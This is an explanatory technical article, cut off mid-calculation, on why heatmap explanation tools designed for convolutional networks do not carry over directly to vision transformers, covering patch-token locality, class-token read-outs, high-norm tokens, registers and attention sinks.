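# Explaining vision transformers: why tools built for convolutional feature maps do not carry over directly

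## What is a vision transformer, and what do convolutional explanation tools assume?

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector and processes the vectors with self-attention, which lets every vector take in information from every other. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) took the design almost unchanged from language processing. They found that, after pre-training on 14 to 300 million images, it matched or beat the best convolutional networks, which had dominated image recognition until then.

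Researchers developed the tools for explaining image models around convolutional networks. In *Explainability of Vision Transformers*, Kashefi, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) observe that most research on explaining vision models covered only that family. These tools usually produce a heatmap, an image-shaped map of scores meant to show which regions mattered for an output. Drawing one requires assuming that numbers from deep inside the network correspond to particular places in the picture. The way convolutional layers work gives good reasons to believe this.

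### Convolutional layers and their feature maps

A convolutional layer takes in an array with a height, a width and a number of channels, and produces another array of the same kind. The first layer's input can be a colour photograph, which has three channels for red, green and blue. The layer holds a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) gives the example of a 5 × 5 filter on a colour image, where each output value connects to a block of 5 × 5 × 3 input values. The layer multiplies those 75 values by the filter's 75 weights, adds up the products, moves the filter along and repeats. The resulting grid of sums, called the filter's feature map, forms one channel of the output.

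Because the filter uses the same weights at every position, an edge that produces a high value in the top left corner produces the same value in the bottom right. If the image shifts, the feature map shifts with it, a property called translation equivariance.

A unit deep in the network depends on a limited region of the image, its receptive field. Each extra layer widens the field by a fixed amount, and subsampling (keeping only every second location, for example) multiplies it. In deep networks the field can grow larger than the image, but pixels near its centre still influence the unit most. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured this influence. They set the gradient to 1 at a unit in the centre of the output and to 0 at all others, then propagated it back to the pixels. Influence fell off from the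 centre roughly along a bell curve, because central pixels have many more paths to the unit than pixels at the edge of the field.

For a stack of n layers with k × k filters and equal weights, the standard deviation of that curve is √(n(k² − 1)/12). The effective field therefore grows with the square root of depth, while the theoretical field grows linearly with depth. Twenty layers of 3 × 3 filters have a theoretical field 41 pixels wide, but the standard deviation is under 4 pixels. The derivation assumes a simplified network, but the trained ones behaved similarly. In a network for segmenting street scenes, Luo and colleagues calculated a theoretical field of 505 × 505 pixels and measured an effective field about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 after. Locality in a convolutional network is therefore a matter of degree, and training reduces it somewhat.

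Many convolutional networks end with global average pooling, which replaces each feature map by its average over all locations before a linear classifier computes the class scores. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, turned this into an explanation tool, class activation mapping. Write fₖ(x, y) for the value of channel k at location (x, y), and wₖ for the weight that connects channel k to the class in question. Leaving out a constant factor and the bias term, the class score is

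S = Σₖ wₖ Fₖ, where Fₖ is the sum of fₖ(x, y) over all locations.

Changing the order of the two sums gives

S = the sum over all locations of M(x, y), where M(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(x, y).

M is the class activation map. It splits the score exactly into one contribution per location, and scaling it up to image size gives the heatmap.

Zhou and colleagues tested the maps by drawing boxes around the highlighted regions in photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. Their best network had a top-5 localisation error of 37.1%, although it was trained without boxes. AlexNet, an older network trained with boxes, had an error of 34.2%. The method required modifying the networks, which in most cases lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points.

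Tools for finding a named concept often treat a layer the same way. In *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) describe a layer as an array with channel, height and width dimensions. They give each channel one weight, then scale the weighted sum up to the size of the image to make a mask for a concept such as "car". They apply this method to both vision transformers and convolutional networks.

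### One image through ViT-B/16

ViT-B/16 is the "Base" vision transformer of Dosovitskiy and colleagues. It uses patches of 16 × 16 pixels and has 12 layers, a width of 768 and about 86 million parameters.

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels is divided into 14 rows of 14 patches, 196 in all. Each patch consists of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which a learned matrix converts into a vector of width 768, called a patch token. The two widths match only because of the patch size. With 32 × 32 patches, the matrix would convert 3,072 numbers into a vector of width 768. The model then adds one more token, [CLS], to the front of the sequence, for a total of 197. [CLS] starts as the same learned vector for every image and has no patch of its own.

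Self-attention by itself ignores the order of the tokens, so the model adds to each one a position embedding, a learned vector for its place in the sequence. At the start of training, these vectors carry no information about rows and columns. By the end, neighbouring patches have similar embeddings, and the row-and-column structure is visible in them. Dosovitskiy and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the model's frozen features, using five images per class, and obtained 64.2% accuracy on ImageNet with position embeddings and 61.4% without them. They call the gap large, but it is less than three points, even though the model without position embeddings received its patches as an unordered set.

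Each of the 12 layers then performs two steps on the tokens z:

z′ = z + MSA(LN(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(LN(z′))

LN is layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers within each token. MSA is multi-head self-attention, the only operation in the layer that moves information between tokens. It consists of 12 heads that work side by side. In each head, learned matrices convert every token into a query, a key and a value, each a vector of d = 64 numbers. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, the head computes

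Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The product QKᵀ is a 197 × 197 matrix with a similarity score for every pair of tokens. Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a moderate range, and the softmax turns each row into positive weights that add up to 1. Multiplying by V then gives each token a weighted average of the values of all 197 tokens. For each token, the layer joins the results of the 12 heads into a vector of width 768 and multiplies it by another learned matrix. A convolutional filter's weights are fixed after training, but a head computes new attention weights for each image, so how much one position contributes to another depends on the image.

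The MLP, or feed-forward layer, handles each token separately. It expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function and compresses them back to 768. The plus signs in the two steps are the residual connections, which add what the layer computed to the vector that entered it. Information about the original patch can therefore survive all 12 layers, although the architecture does not guarantee that it will.

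The final output still has 197 tokens of width 768. Removing [CLS] and arranging the other 196 by patch position gives a 14 × 14 × 768 array. A convolutional layer's output has the same form, and two of the networks that Zhou and colleagues adapted even have a final grid of 14 × 14. A tool built for arrays of height, width and channels will therefore run on the rearranged tokens and return a picture, but that doesn't show that the picture is meaningful.

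### Reading the class from [CLS] or from the patch tokens

In the original design, the classifier receives only the final [CLS] token. The 196 patch tokens that leave the last layer have no effect on the class score, so the gradient of the score with respect to them is zero. Anything a patch contributes must enter [CLS] through attention, at the latest in layer 12. In that layer, as *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) points out, the only attention weights the model needs are those of [CLS]. The choice of layer therefore matters for Grad-CAM, a successor of class activation mapping that weights channels by their gradients, because it produces an all-zero map when applied to the final patch tokens.

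The alternative is to average the patch tokens, as a convolutional network averages its locations. Dosovitskiy and colleagues got very poor results when they first tried this, and traced the trouble to the learning rate; with a suitable one the two read-outs performed about equally. Later comparisons differ by small amounts, and in both directions:

- Beyer, Zhai and Kolesnikov (2022), in *Better plain ViT baselines for ImageNet-1k*, trained the smaller ViT-S/16 for 300 epochs and reached 80.0% with averaging against 78.2% with [CLS].
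- *Self-Organizing Visual Prototypes for Non-Parametric Representation Learning* (2025), which trains without labels, reports 70.0% for [CLS] and 67.8% for averaged patches in a nearest-neighbour test.
- *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) found [CLS], averaging and a third option, a final attention step that pools the tokens with learned weights, to be similar in accuracy. Its reason for dropping [CLS] was memory. With 14-pixel patches the extra token raises the count from 256 to 257, and the hardware pads that to the next multiple of 128.
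- *Towards Robust Vision Transformer* (2021) reports a slight gain in accuracy from removing [CLS], and a large one in resistance to images altered to mislead the model.

Accuracy gives no strong reason to prefer either read-out, and both remain in use. The choice matters more for explanation because it affects what the patch tokens contain. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the class from frozen activations, on individual tokens of ViT-B/32. The probes did very poorly in the model trained with [CLS]. In the model trained with averaging, they did poorly in early layers and much better in late ones, as in ResNet50, a standard convolutional network. A likely reason is that averaging connects every final token directly to the class score, so training puts class information into each of them. The probes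 tested only for class information, so a token on which they did poorly can still describe its own patch well.

### What the convolutional tools assume

Class activation mapping depends on three properties of the network it explains. Other tools that treat a layer as a grid of channels depend on at least some of them.

*Each position in the map corresponds to a place in the image.* Scaling a 14 × 14 map up to 224 × 224 pixels makes sense only if the value in row 3, column 5 concerns the corresponding part of the image. Convolutional networks support this assumption because their receptive fields are limited and weighted towards the centre. In a ViT, the assumption is doubtful because a single self-attention layer can make every token depend on the whole image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the average distance that attention spans, which they treat as the counterpart of receptive field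 size. They found that some heads in the lowest layers already attended to most of the image, while others stayed close to their own patch. However, residual connections and feed-forward layers act on each token separately, which helps tie a token to its own patch. The architecture does not determine how strong that tie is, so it has to be measured in trained models.

*A channel represents the same pattern at every location.* The map M uses one weight wₖ for channel k at all locations, so a high value in that channel must indicate the same pattern wherever it occurs. A convolutional layer provides for this by applying the same filters everywhere. The assumption is less certain in a ViT because of its position embeddings, even though the ViT also applies the same embedding matrix to every patch and the same query, key, value and feed-forward weights to every token. Two identical patches of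 blue sky in opposite corners enter the first layer as different vectors because their position embeddings differ. Attention then mixes in context from the rest of the image, and the [CLS] token uses the same 768 channels but doesn't represent any location. The spatial norms of a concept vector also rely on this assumption, since they compare the strength of a concept direction between the locations of a layer.

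*Every place reaches the output by the same route.* The class score splits exactly into M(x, y) because average pooling gives all locations equal weight. Some convolutional networks lack this property too. AlexNet and VGGnet end in fully connected layers, which have separate weights for each location, so Zhou and colleagues had to remove those layers before applying their method. A ViT that classifies from its [CLS] token may not meet the assumption either, because patches reach [CLS] through attention weights that differ between patches, heads, layers and images, and information from one patch can pass through the tokens of several others on the way. If a ViT instead averages its patch tokens and applies a linear classifier, its score does split into one term per token, but each term is the contribution of a place in the image only if the token's position stands for that place.

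### Transformers with local windows

Some image transformers stay much closer to the convolutional pattern. *Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) proposes a general-purpose replacement for convolutional networks that begins with patches of 4 × 4 pixels and restricts attention to windows of 7 × 7 patches. Every second layer shifts the windows by about half their width so information can cross their borders. Between stages, the model merges each group of 2 × 2 neighbouring tokens into one. For a 224-pixel image, the grid shrinks from 56 × 56 to 28 × 28, 14 × 14 and finally 7 × 7, the same resolutions as in a typical ResNet.

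Swin also has no position embeddings at the input, so identical patches in different corners enter the first layer as identical vectors. Instead, it adds to each attention score a learned number that depends only on the offset between the two tokens within their window. Liu and colleagues found that also adding the usual position embeddings made performance slightly worse. Swin averages its final tokens for the read-out, as *Maximizing the Position Embedding for Vision Transformers with Global Average Pooling* (2025) notes in a survey of which models use a class token.

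All three assumptions therefore hold better in Swin than in a plain ViT, at least in the early stages. In the last stage, at this image size, the 7 × 7 grid fits exactly into one window, so every token can again receive information from the whole image.

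## Does a patch token still describe its own patch?

In every layer of a vision transformer, self-attention adds content from the rest of the image to each patch token, while the residual connection carries the token's earlier content forward. Whether a token in a deep layer still describes its own patch depends on the balance between the two. Researchers have measured that balance in several ways, and their results do not always agree.

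### Mixing against the residual path

Take an image with only three patches, whose tokens start with the contents a, b and c. To keep the arithmetic simple, leave out normalisation and the feed-forward layers, assume a single head that passes content on unchanged, and let every layer use the same attention matrix:

| | from token 1 | from token 2 | from token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| to token 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
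| to token 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| to token 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Without a residual connection, token 1 becomes 0.4a + 0.3b + 0.3c after one layer. In the second layer the weight of a falls to 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.34, and b and c have 0.33 each. After a third layer the three tokens are practically identical.

With a residual connection, the layer adds the average to the existing token. Token 1 becomes a + (0.4a + 0.3b + 0.3c) = 1.4a + 0.3b + 0.3c, so a makes up 1.4 of a total weight of 2, or 70%. After the second layer the token is 2.14a + 0.93b + 0.93c, and the share of a is 53.5%. The residual connection only slows the mixing. Over the 12 layers of a ViT-B, a keeps a large share only if attention adds little compared with what is already in the token. The last row below shows a model in which each layer adds only a tenth of the average.

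| Share of a in token 1 | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No residual | 40% | 34% | 33.4% | 33.3% |
| Residual, attention at full size | 70% | 53.5% | 44.4% | 33.4% |
| Residual, attention at one tenth | 94.5% | 89.5% | 84.9% | 57.3% |

After n layers the share is 1/3 + (2/3)rⁿ, where r is 0.1, 0.55 and about 0.918 in the three rows. Trained models are less regular. Their learned matrices can store content from other tokens in different directions from the token's own content, so both remain readable. The feed-forward layers can also rewrite either one.

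*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* reports an early measurement of the balance in trained models, dividing the length of the vector on the residual path by the length of what the layer adds to it. This ratio was much higher in a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet than in ResNet50. The ViT's layers contributed a lot to the patch tokens in the first half of the network and little in the second half, while the order was reversed for [CLS].

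The same researchers computed effective receptive fields. In a ViT-B/32, the fields measured after the residual connection depended strongly on the token's own patch, even in deep layers. In the fields measured just before that connection, the patch no longer stood out in the later attention steps. The residual path therefore accounts for much of the link between a token and its own patch. But the vector on that path at layer 8 contains everything the token has gathered in layers 1 to 7, including content from other patches. A high ratio late in the network therefore means that the token has stopped changing much, though its content may still include information from other patches.

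### Three claims about what a token contains

Saying that a token "describes its patch" can mean three different things:

- *Presence:* the token contains information about its patch, such as its colour, texture or position.
- *Dominance:* the token contains mostly that, and comparatively little about the rest of the image.
- *Use:* the model treats the token as information about that place when it computes its output.

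In the last column of the table above, *a* is present in every row but makes up more than half of the token in only one. For a heatmap to show where a feature occurs, the feature shown at each patch must come mainly from that patch, so the presence of *a* is not enough. If the heatmap is meant to explain the model's output, the output must also depend on that feature.

### Is information about the patch present?

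The 2021 study used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare tokens from the final block with input patches, across about 10,000 images at a time. The CKA score for a patch position and a token position is high if images that look alike at the first also have similar tokens at the second. In ViTs trained with a [CLS] token, each token from the interior of the image scored highest with its own patch. Tokens at the edge also scored high with other edge patches. The final feature maps of ResNets were less well localised, with similar scores across a broad area.

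Part of that difference comes from the read-out. A ViT trained with average pooling in place of [CLS] had much less localised final tokens, which fits the results of the paper's classification probes. This suggests that a ViT with a [CLS] token can preserve location better in its last layer than a convolutional network does. But the CKA score can peak at the right patch even if the token is only weakly related to any patch. The result therefore supports the claim that a token retains some information about its own patch, but doesn't establish whether that information makes up most of what the token represents.

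In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) found that patch tokens in a ViT-B/16 still describe their own patches through most of the network, but not in the last layer. Single channels in the feed-forward layers responded to specific regions of the image. One channel in layer 5, for example, was active on nearly all the gravel in a photograph and inactive on the lizard standing on it. In the last layer, the responses were fairly uniform across the image. The researchers then applied the classifier trained on [CLS], without retraining, to each final patch token. Its ImageNet accuracy averaged 75.75% over the patch positions and reached 80.16% at the best position, compared with 84.20% on [CLS]. They concluded that the last layer works like a learned average pooling, after which all tokens contain roughly the same information.

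That conclusion goes further than the classification result, which shows that class information has reached the patch tokens but not that they have lost information about their own patches. The findings also still conflict, because the 2021 study's probes could barely classify images from single patch tokens in a [CLS] model. The two groups used different models and training data. Training also doesn't directly constrain the final patch tokens in a [CLS] model, so their content could plausibly vary between models. The second-to-last block of such a model is therefore the safer choice for a tool that needs local content.

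A more direct test is to try to reconstruct the patch. Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, trained linear decoders to recover six descriptions of a patch from its frozen token: average colour, colour histogram, edge orientations, energy at different spatial frequencies, texture patterns and a compressed version of the raw pixels. They compared two ways of training without labels. The first, DINO, trains a network to produce matching [CLS] outputs for different crops of the same image. The second adds iBOT, which hides some patches and trains the network to predict, at each hidden position, the output of a teacher copy that receives the complete crop. DINOv2 and DINOv3, two widely used families of image models, combine both objectives.

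Weng and colleagues trained pairs of models with and without iBOT at four sizes, keeping the other settings the same within each size. In the smaller ViT-S and ViT-B, adding iBOT left the decoders' scores largely unchanged, with slight gains for average colour and edges in the final layer. In ViT-L and ViT-H, all six scores fell in the last block, and edges and texture fell most in ViT-H. Some scores in earlier layers of the large models rose a little, so the loss is concentrated at the end of the network. A lower score means that a linear decoder recovers the information less well, but the information could still be present in a form that the decoder cannot recover.

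The study also included MAE and SimMIM, two ViT-B/16 models trained to reconstruct hidden pixels. Their deep tokens scored well for average colour and raw pixels, as expected from that objective.

Information about position follows a similar pattern. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025), Li, Salehi and colleagues trained linear probes to predict a patch's coordinates from its token in DINOv2-Large. The probes' error rose markedly at layer 21 of 24. For all the training methods above, there is therefore good evidence that tokens retain information about their own patches through most of the network, but the evidence is weaker for the last few layers, especially in large models.

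### Does the token contain mostly its patch?

Dominance is harder to test because there is no agreed unit for the amount of content in a vector. One approach is to check what else the token resembles. *Locality-Attending Vision Transformer* (2026) measures the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of each patch token with its eight neighbours and with [CLS]. Both comparisons are necessary because tokens that had all collapsed into one summary of the image would also resemble their neighbours. In a plain ViT, the patch tokens lost distinct local information and became more like [CLS] with depth. The paper's modified architecture kept the similarity to [CLS] substantially lower.

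Such a measurement gives different results at different points in the layer. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, measured the similarity between [CLS] and the patch tokens before and after each step inside a DINOv2 ViT-L, averaged over 1,000 images. Self-attention made the two token types much more alike. The layer normalisation before the next attention step then brought their similarity close to zero, and in some models below it. This can happen because a few dimensions are large in only one of the two types, so rescaling those dimensions separates the types. Attention reads the normalised tokens, so a high similarity between the raw tokens is weak evidence that the patch tokens have lost their local content.

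Marouani and colleagues also found that processing [CLS] and patch tokens with the same weights hurts segmentation, the task of labelling each region of an image with its class. When they gave the two token types separate normalisation weights, average segmentation performance rose from 64.5 to 65.6 mIoU (mean intersection over union, the percentage overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes). Classification accuracy fell slightly, from 85.4% to 85.1%. Giving the two token types more separate layers in the first half of the network improved segmentation a little further. Doing so only in the second half brought no improvement over the original model.

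Another approach is to look for information in the token that its patch alone could not supply. Whether two patches belong to the same object is information of this kind. Li and colleagues trained a probe to predict it from a pair of tokens x and y, using the score σ(xᵀWy + b), where W and b are learned and σ turns the result into a probability. On ADE20K, a collection of labelled scenes, always answering "different objects" gives 72.6% accuracy. The probe's best results, and the relative depth at which it reached them (0 is the first layer and 1 the last), were:

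| Model | Training | Best accuracy | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | self-supervised, DINO and iBOT | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet labels | 84.2% | 0.39 |
| CLIP ViT-L | matching images to captions | 82.9% | 0.65 |
| MAE ViT-L | reconstructing hidden pixels | 76.3% | 0.13 |

MAE has the weakest result here, although in Weng and colleagues' decoding tests, the deep tokens of a smaller MAE kept much of the patch's appearance. Preserving a patch's appearance and grouping the patch with the rest of its object are evidently different abilities, and a training method can favour one over the other.

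What the tokens in DINOv2-Large represent also changes with depth. Li and colleagues made a test image with two identical red cars, a third red car of another make and a red boat. The probe's scores followed surface appearance in early layers and individual objects in the middle layers. In later layers, the probe increasingly grouped all the cars together. By then, the tokens of the two identical cars had lost much of the information that distinguished one car's location from the other's.

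Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, a study by a single independent researcher, showed that the overall accuracy hides a strong effect of distance. In DINOv3-Large, the probability that the probe assigned two patches to the same large object was 0.74 when they were less than 3 patches apart and 0.50 when they were more than 22 apart. The curve fits

P(same | d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

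where d is the distance in patches, λ sets how quickly the probability falls, and c is the level at which it flattens out. On COCO, a second collection of labelled photographs, λ was about 5.5 and c about 0.43. CLIP had similar values (7.6 and 0.42), and MAE had too weak a signal to fit. Singal points out that some decline is expected, because nearby patches look alike. The more informative part is the constant c, which goes together with class. The probe mistook two objects of the same class for one object more often than two objects of different classes, by 12 to 13 percentage points. A simple threshold on cosine similarity gave a gap of only 5 to 6 points.

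Tokens in the middle and late layers of these models therefore contain a good deal of information about the surrounding object and its class, so a strong response to "car" at one position may come from the rest of the car. This doesn't prove that information about the surroundings outweighs information about the patch itself. The case that a token mainly describes its own patch is strongest for early layers and, among the training methods, for pixel reconstruction.

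### Segmentation scores and long training

Deep ViT tokens do well on segmentation benchmarks, which are often used as evidence that patch tokens are local. But human annotators give a whole building one label, so a token that encoded "building" and nothing about the window in its patch would still count as correct.

Weng and colleagues showed the difference with a second test. They cut a crop from an image, enlarged it, and matched each of its tokens to the most similar token of the full image. If tokens are spatially distinct, the match should fall inside the cropped area. Adding iBOT made this matching substantially worse in ViT-S and ViT-B but preserved or improved it in ViT-L and ViT-H. Segmentation improved at all four sizes. Object tracking in video, which relies on matching patches between frames, followed the matching results, getting worse in the small models and slightly better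 in the large ones. When two dogs overlapped, the ViT-B with iBOT was more likely to swap them.

The length of training also matters. *DINOv3* (2025) tracked two models, with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, during self-supervised training. Image classification from [CLS] improved throughout, but segmentation from the patch tokens declined after about 200,000 iterations, and in the larger model it fell below its early level. At 200,000 iterations, a map of the similarity between one patch token and all others was smooth and concentrated around the relevant region. By 600,000, many unrelated patches also had high similarity. The similarity between [CLS] and the patch tokens gradually rose too. The model had registers, which are extra tokens for storing global information, and its token norms stayed stable, so this decline is distinct from the problem of patch tokens that lose their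 local content and acquire very large norms.

The remedy in *DINOv3*, called Gram anchoring, uses an earlier version of the network as a reference. Let X_S be the matrix of patch tokens from the current network, with one row per patch and every row scaled to length 1, and let X_G be the same matrix from the earlier network. Training then adds the loss

L = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

Each entry of X_S X_Sᵀ is the cosine similarity of two patches, so the loss penalises changes in these similarities but lets the tokens themselves change. The researchers applied the loss only after a million iterations, and segmentation improved significantly within the next 10,000.

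The decline appears in more than one model. *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning* (2025) calls it "self-supervised dense degradation" and reports that choosing an earlier checkpoint, using a measure that needs no labelled data, raised mIoU by 3.0% on average. Distillation is another remedy besides Gram anchoring. *CODI* (2026) reports that, on the small ViT-S/14, its distillation method scored 1.2 mIoU higher than Gram anchoring when both started from a trained DINOv2, and 2.9 higher when it trained from scratch.

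Restoring the similarities between patches doesn't necessarily restore what each token contains about its own patch. When Weng and colleagues anchored their models to a network trained with DINO alone, the ViT-B became much better at matching patches. In the ViT-L, colour and texture became easier to decode in deep layers, but matching did not consistently improve. Two models of the same architecture can differ in locality because of their objective, size or training time, so anyone drawing a heatmap has to check the locality of the particular checkpoint.

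### Does the model use the token as information about that place?

The results so far show what an outside probe can find in a token, but learning what the model uses requires intervening in its computation. Ghiasi and colleagues did this by cutting [CLS] off from the patches in layers 1 to 11 of their ViT-B/16, so that it could collect information from the image only in layer 12. The model still classified 78.61% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 84.20% normally. The patch tokens can evidently gather most of what the classifier needs without help from [CLS], but the experiment doesn't show whether each token supplies information about its own patch or about the whole image.

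At layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, Li and colleagues isolated the component of each patch token that their probe used to recognise objects and shuffled it among the image's patches, leaving the rest of each token unchanged. With retrained read-outs, segmentation by class fell from 44.1 to 39.2 mIoU, and segmentation of individual objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2. The model's DINO training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675, so the model depends to some extent on having this information in the right token. But shuffling also creates combinations within a token that never occur in normal operation, which could account for part of these effects. Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal relationship between object grouping and performance on other tasks.

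In large models, the final patch tokens may contribute little to the output. In *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, Lappe and Giese (2025) tested four sizes of DINOv2 with registers. They let [CLS] attend only to the patches or only to the registers in the last attention layer, then compared the result with the normal output, leaving out the residual connection of [CLS]. In the small and base models, the output from patches alone agreed almost perfectly with the normal one, as measured by CKA. This agreement did not hold in the large and giant models, and in the giant model the output from registers alone was closer to the normal one. A classifier trained on one normal output per class also performed poorly on patch-only outputs from the two larger models.

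Removing the registers doesn't solve this. Lappe and Giese found a very similar separation in large models without them, because [CLS] has its own residual connection and can carry forward what it collected in earlier layers. The information must have come from the patches, since registers and [CLS] start out the same for every image. But it left the patch tokens before the last layer, and a register's position in the sequence doesn't indicate where in the image its content came from.

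## Why do some patch tokens have very large norms, and what do they do to heatmaps?

In many vision transformers, a small share of patch tokens develop norms several times larger than the rest and lose much of the information about their own patches, which ordinary tokens keep through most of the network. These high-norm tokens tend to lie on plain background, yet they often appear as the brightest spots in a heatmap.

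Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, came across these large-norm tokens while trying to explain why LOST worked well with DINO but poorly with its successor, DINOv2. LOST finds objects without labels by comparing patch features, and DINOv2 did well at segmentation and depth estimation. DINOv2's attention maps had isolated peaks in empty parts of the image. Maps from DeiT-III, which learns from class labels, and OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, had them too, but maps from the original DINO did not.

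### Where high-norm tokens appear and what they contain

Darcet and colleagues compared token norms at the output of the largest DINOv2 model, the 40-layer ViT-g. Most norms were below 100, but a separate group of tokens, 2.37% of the total, had norms above 150. That is about six tokens in a 16 × 16 grid. They chose the cutoff of 150 by hand, and other models need different values.

The high-norm tokens separated from the rest around layer 15, and they appeared only after the first third of training. Of six DINOv2 sizes, only the three largest had them. OpenCLIP and DeiT-III already had them at the Base size, so training method seems to matter as well as size. Darcet and colleagues say they could not fully determine the cause.

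The image patches corresponding to these tokens closely resembled their four neighbours and lay more often near the border than in the centre. The subject of a photograph is usually in the middle, so the border tends to show background.

To find out what the tokens contain, the researchers trained linear probes on single tokens from ViT-g:

| Probe | Ordinary token | High-norm token | [CLS] |
|---|---|---|---|
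| Position in the grid, accuracy | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Position, average distance from the right place | 0.79 | 5.09 | – |
| Pixels of the patch, error | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
| ImageNet class, accuracy | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Aircraft model, accuracy | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Car model, accuracy | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

High-norm tokens hold less information about their own patch and more about the whole image than other tokens do. They still keep some local information, since 22.8% accuracy at predicting a token's position is far above chance for a grid with hundreds of positions. They hold slightly more class information than other tokens on ImageNet and far more on aircraft and cars, where the classes differ only in detail.

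### Storage in redundant patches, and registers as the remedy

Darcet and colleagues proposed that large, well-trained models reuse the tokens of redundant patches to store information about the whole image. A patch of plain sky, for example, adds little to what its neighbours already supply, so overwriting its token barely raises the training loss. But it can make a heatmap built from patch tokens misleading, because the overwritten token no longer reliably describes the patch at its position.

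*Vision Transformers Need Registers* addresses the large norms by giving the model extra tokens, called registers. Like [CLS], a register starts as a learned vector and takes part in attention in every layer, but the model discards it at the output. Four registers add less than 2% to the computation, but the model has to be trained with them.

In all three families, models trained with registers had no patch tokens with unusually high norms. In DINOv2, the high norms were in the registers, along with the global information. A probe for aircraft models reached 71.1% accuracy on a single register, compared with 73.3% on the high-norm tokens of a model without registers. A position probe reached 65.8% on the other patch tokens with registers and 66.3% without, so registers remove the outliers but don't make ordinary tokens more local.

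Adding registers greatly improved object discovery with LOST for two of the three model families. On the VOC 2007 photographs, the share of images in which LOST correctly located an object rose from 35.3% to 55.4% for DINOv2 and from 11.7% to 27.1% for DeiT-III. For OpenCLIP it fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%. The researchers ran LOST on OpenCLIP's value vectors, in which the high-norm tokens did not stand out even without registers. The harm from these tokens therefore depends on which vectors a tool uses. Segmentation from the patch tokens changed much less, from 46.6 to 47.9 mIoU for DINOv2.

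Registers have since become common. DINOv3 has them, and *ViT-5* (2026), an updated design for the plain ViT, includes four by default. The paper attributes the model's cleaner attention maps to registers and relative position embeddings together.

### How one high-norm token distorts a map

The extra length of a high-norm token comes from very few channels. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines these extreme values, which it calls massive activations, mainly in language models but also in image models. In the ViT-L versions of CLIP and DINOv2, fewer than four values in an image were far larger than all others, and they were always in the same channels but in varying patch tokens. An MAE of the same size had no massive activations, only one channel with large values in every token.

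Suppose a ViT has 768 channels and 196 patches, and its ordinary tokens have channel values with a magnitude of about 1 and norms of 25 to 30. Twenty patches show the object, 175 show background, and one further background patch has a high-norm token, with a value of 200 in one channel and a norm of about 202. The table gives each patch's score in three kinds of map. The figure in brackets is the patch's brightness when the highest score is scaled to 100%.

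| Map | Background patch | Object patch | High-norm token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token norm | 25 (12%) | 30 (15%) | 202 (100%) |
| Dot product with a fixed direction | 0 (0%) | 15 (75%) | 20 (100%) |
| Attention weight from [CLS] | 0.2% (0.7%) | 1.6% (5%) | 31.5% (100%) |

In the map of token norms, the outlier takes up most of the brightness scale, so the difference between object and background shrinks to less than three percentage points, too little for a viewer to notice.

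Class activation maps and many concept maps score each token by its dot product with a direction. If the direction has length 1, the score equals the token's norm times the cosine of the angle between the two. The object token has a norm of 30 and a cosine of 0.5, so it scores 15. The empty patch has a value of 200 in the massive channel. The direction's weight there is only 0.1, but this still contributes 0.1 × 200 = 20, so the empty patch scores higher than the object. If the weight were negative, the empty patch would get an extremely low score instead.

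Dividing each score by the token's norm helps here, since it leaves 0.5 for the object and 0.1 for the outlier. But if the direction had a weight of 0.6 in the massive channel, the outlier's cosine would be about 0.59, and dividing by the norm would not help. Even a correctly low score is weak evidence of what the patch contains, because the outlier token has lost much of its local content.

High-norm tokens affect the attention map through layer normalisation, which divides each token by the standard deviation of its values before attention. Here the standard deviation is about 7.3, so the massive value becomes about 27 and the others shrink to about 0.14. High-norm tokens therefore enter the attention step as nearly the same vector, whatever their patches show, and get nearly the same key. In trained models, this key tends to match many queries well, which makes each of these tokens an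 attention sink, a token that receives a large share of the attention regardless of its content.

Suppose the [CLS] query scores 0 with background keys, 2 with object keys and 5 with the outlier's key. Leaving out the attention of [CLS] to itself, the softmax gives the outlier

e⁵ / (e⁵ + 20e² + 175) = 148.4 / 471.2 = 31.5%.

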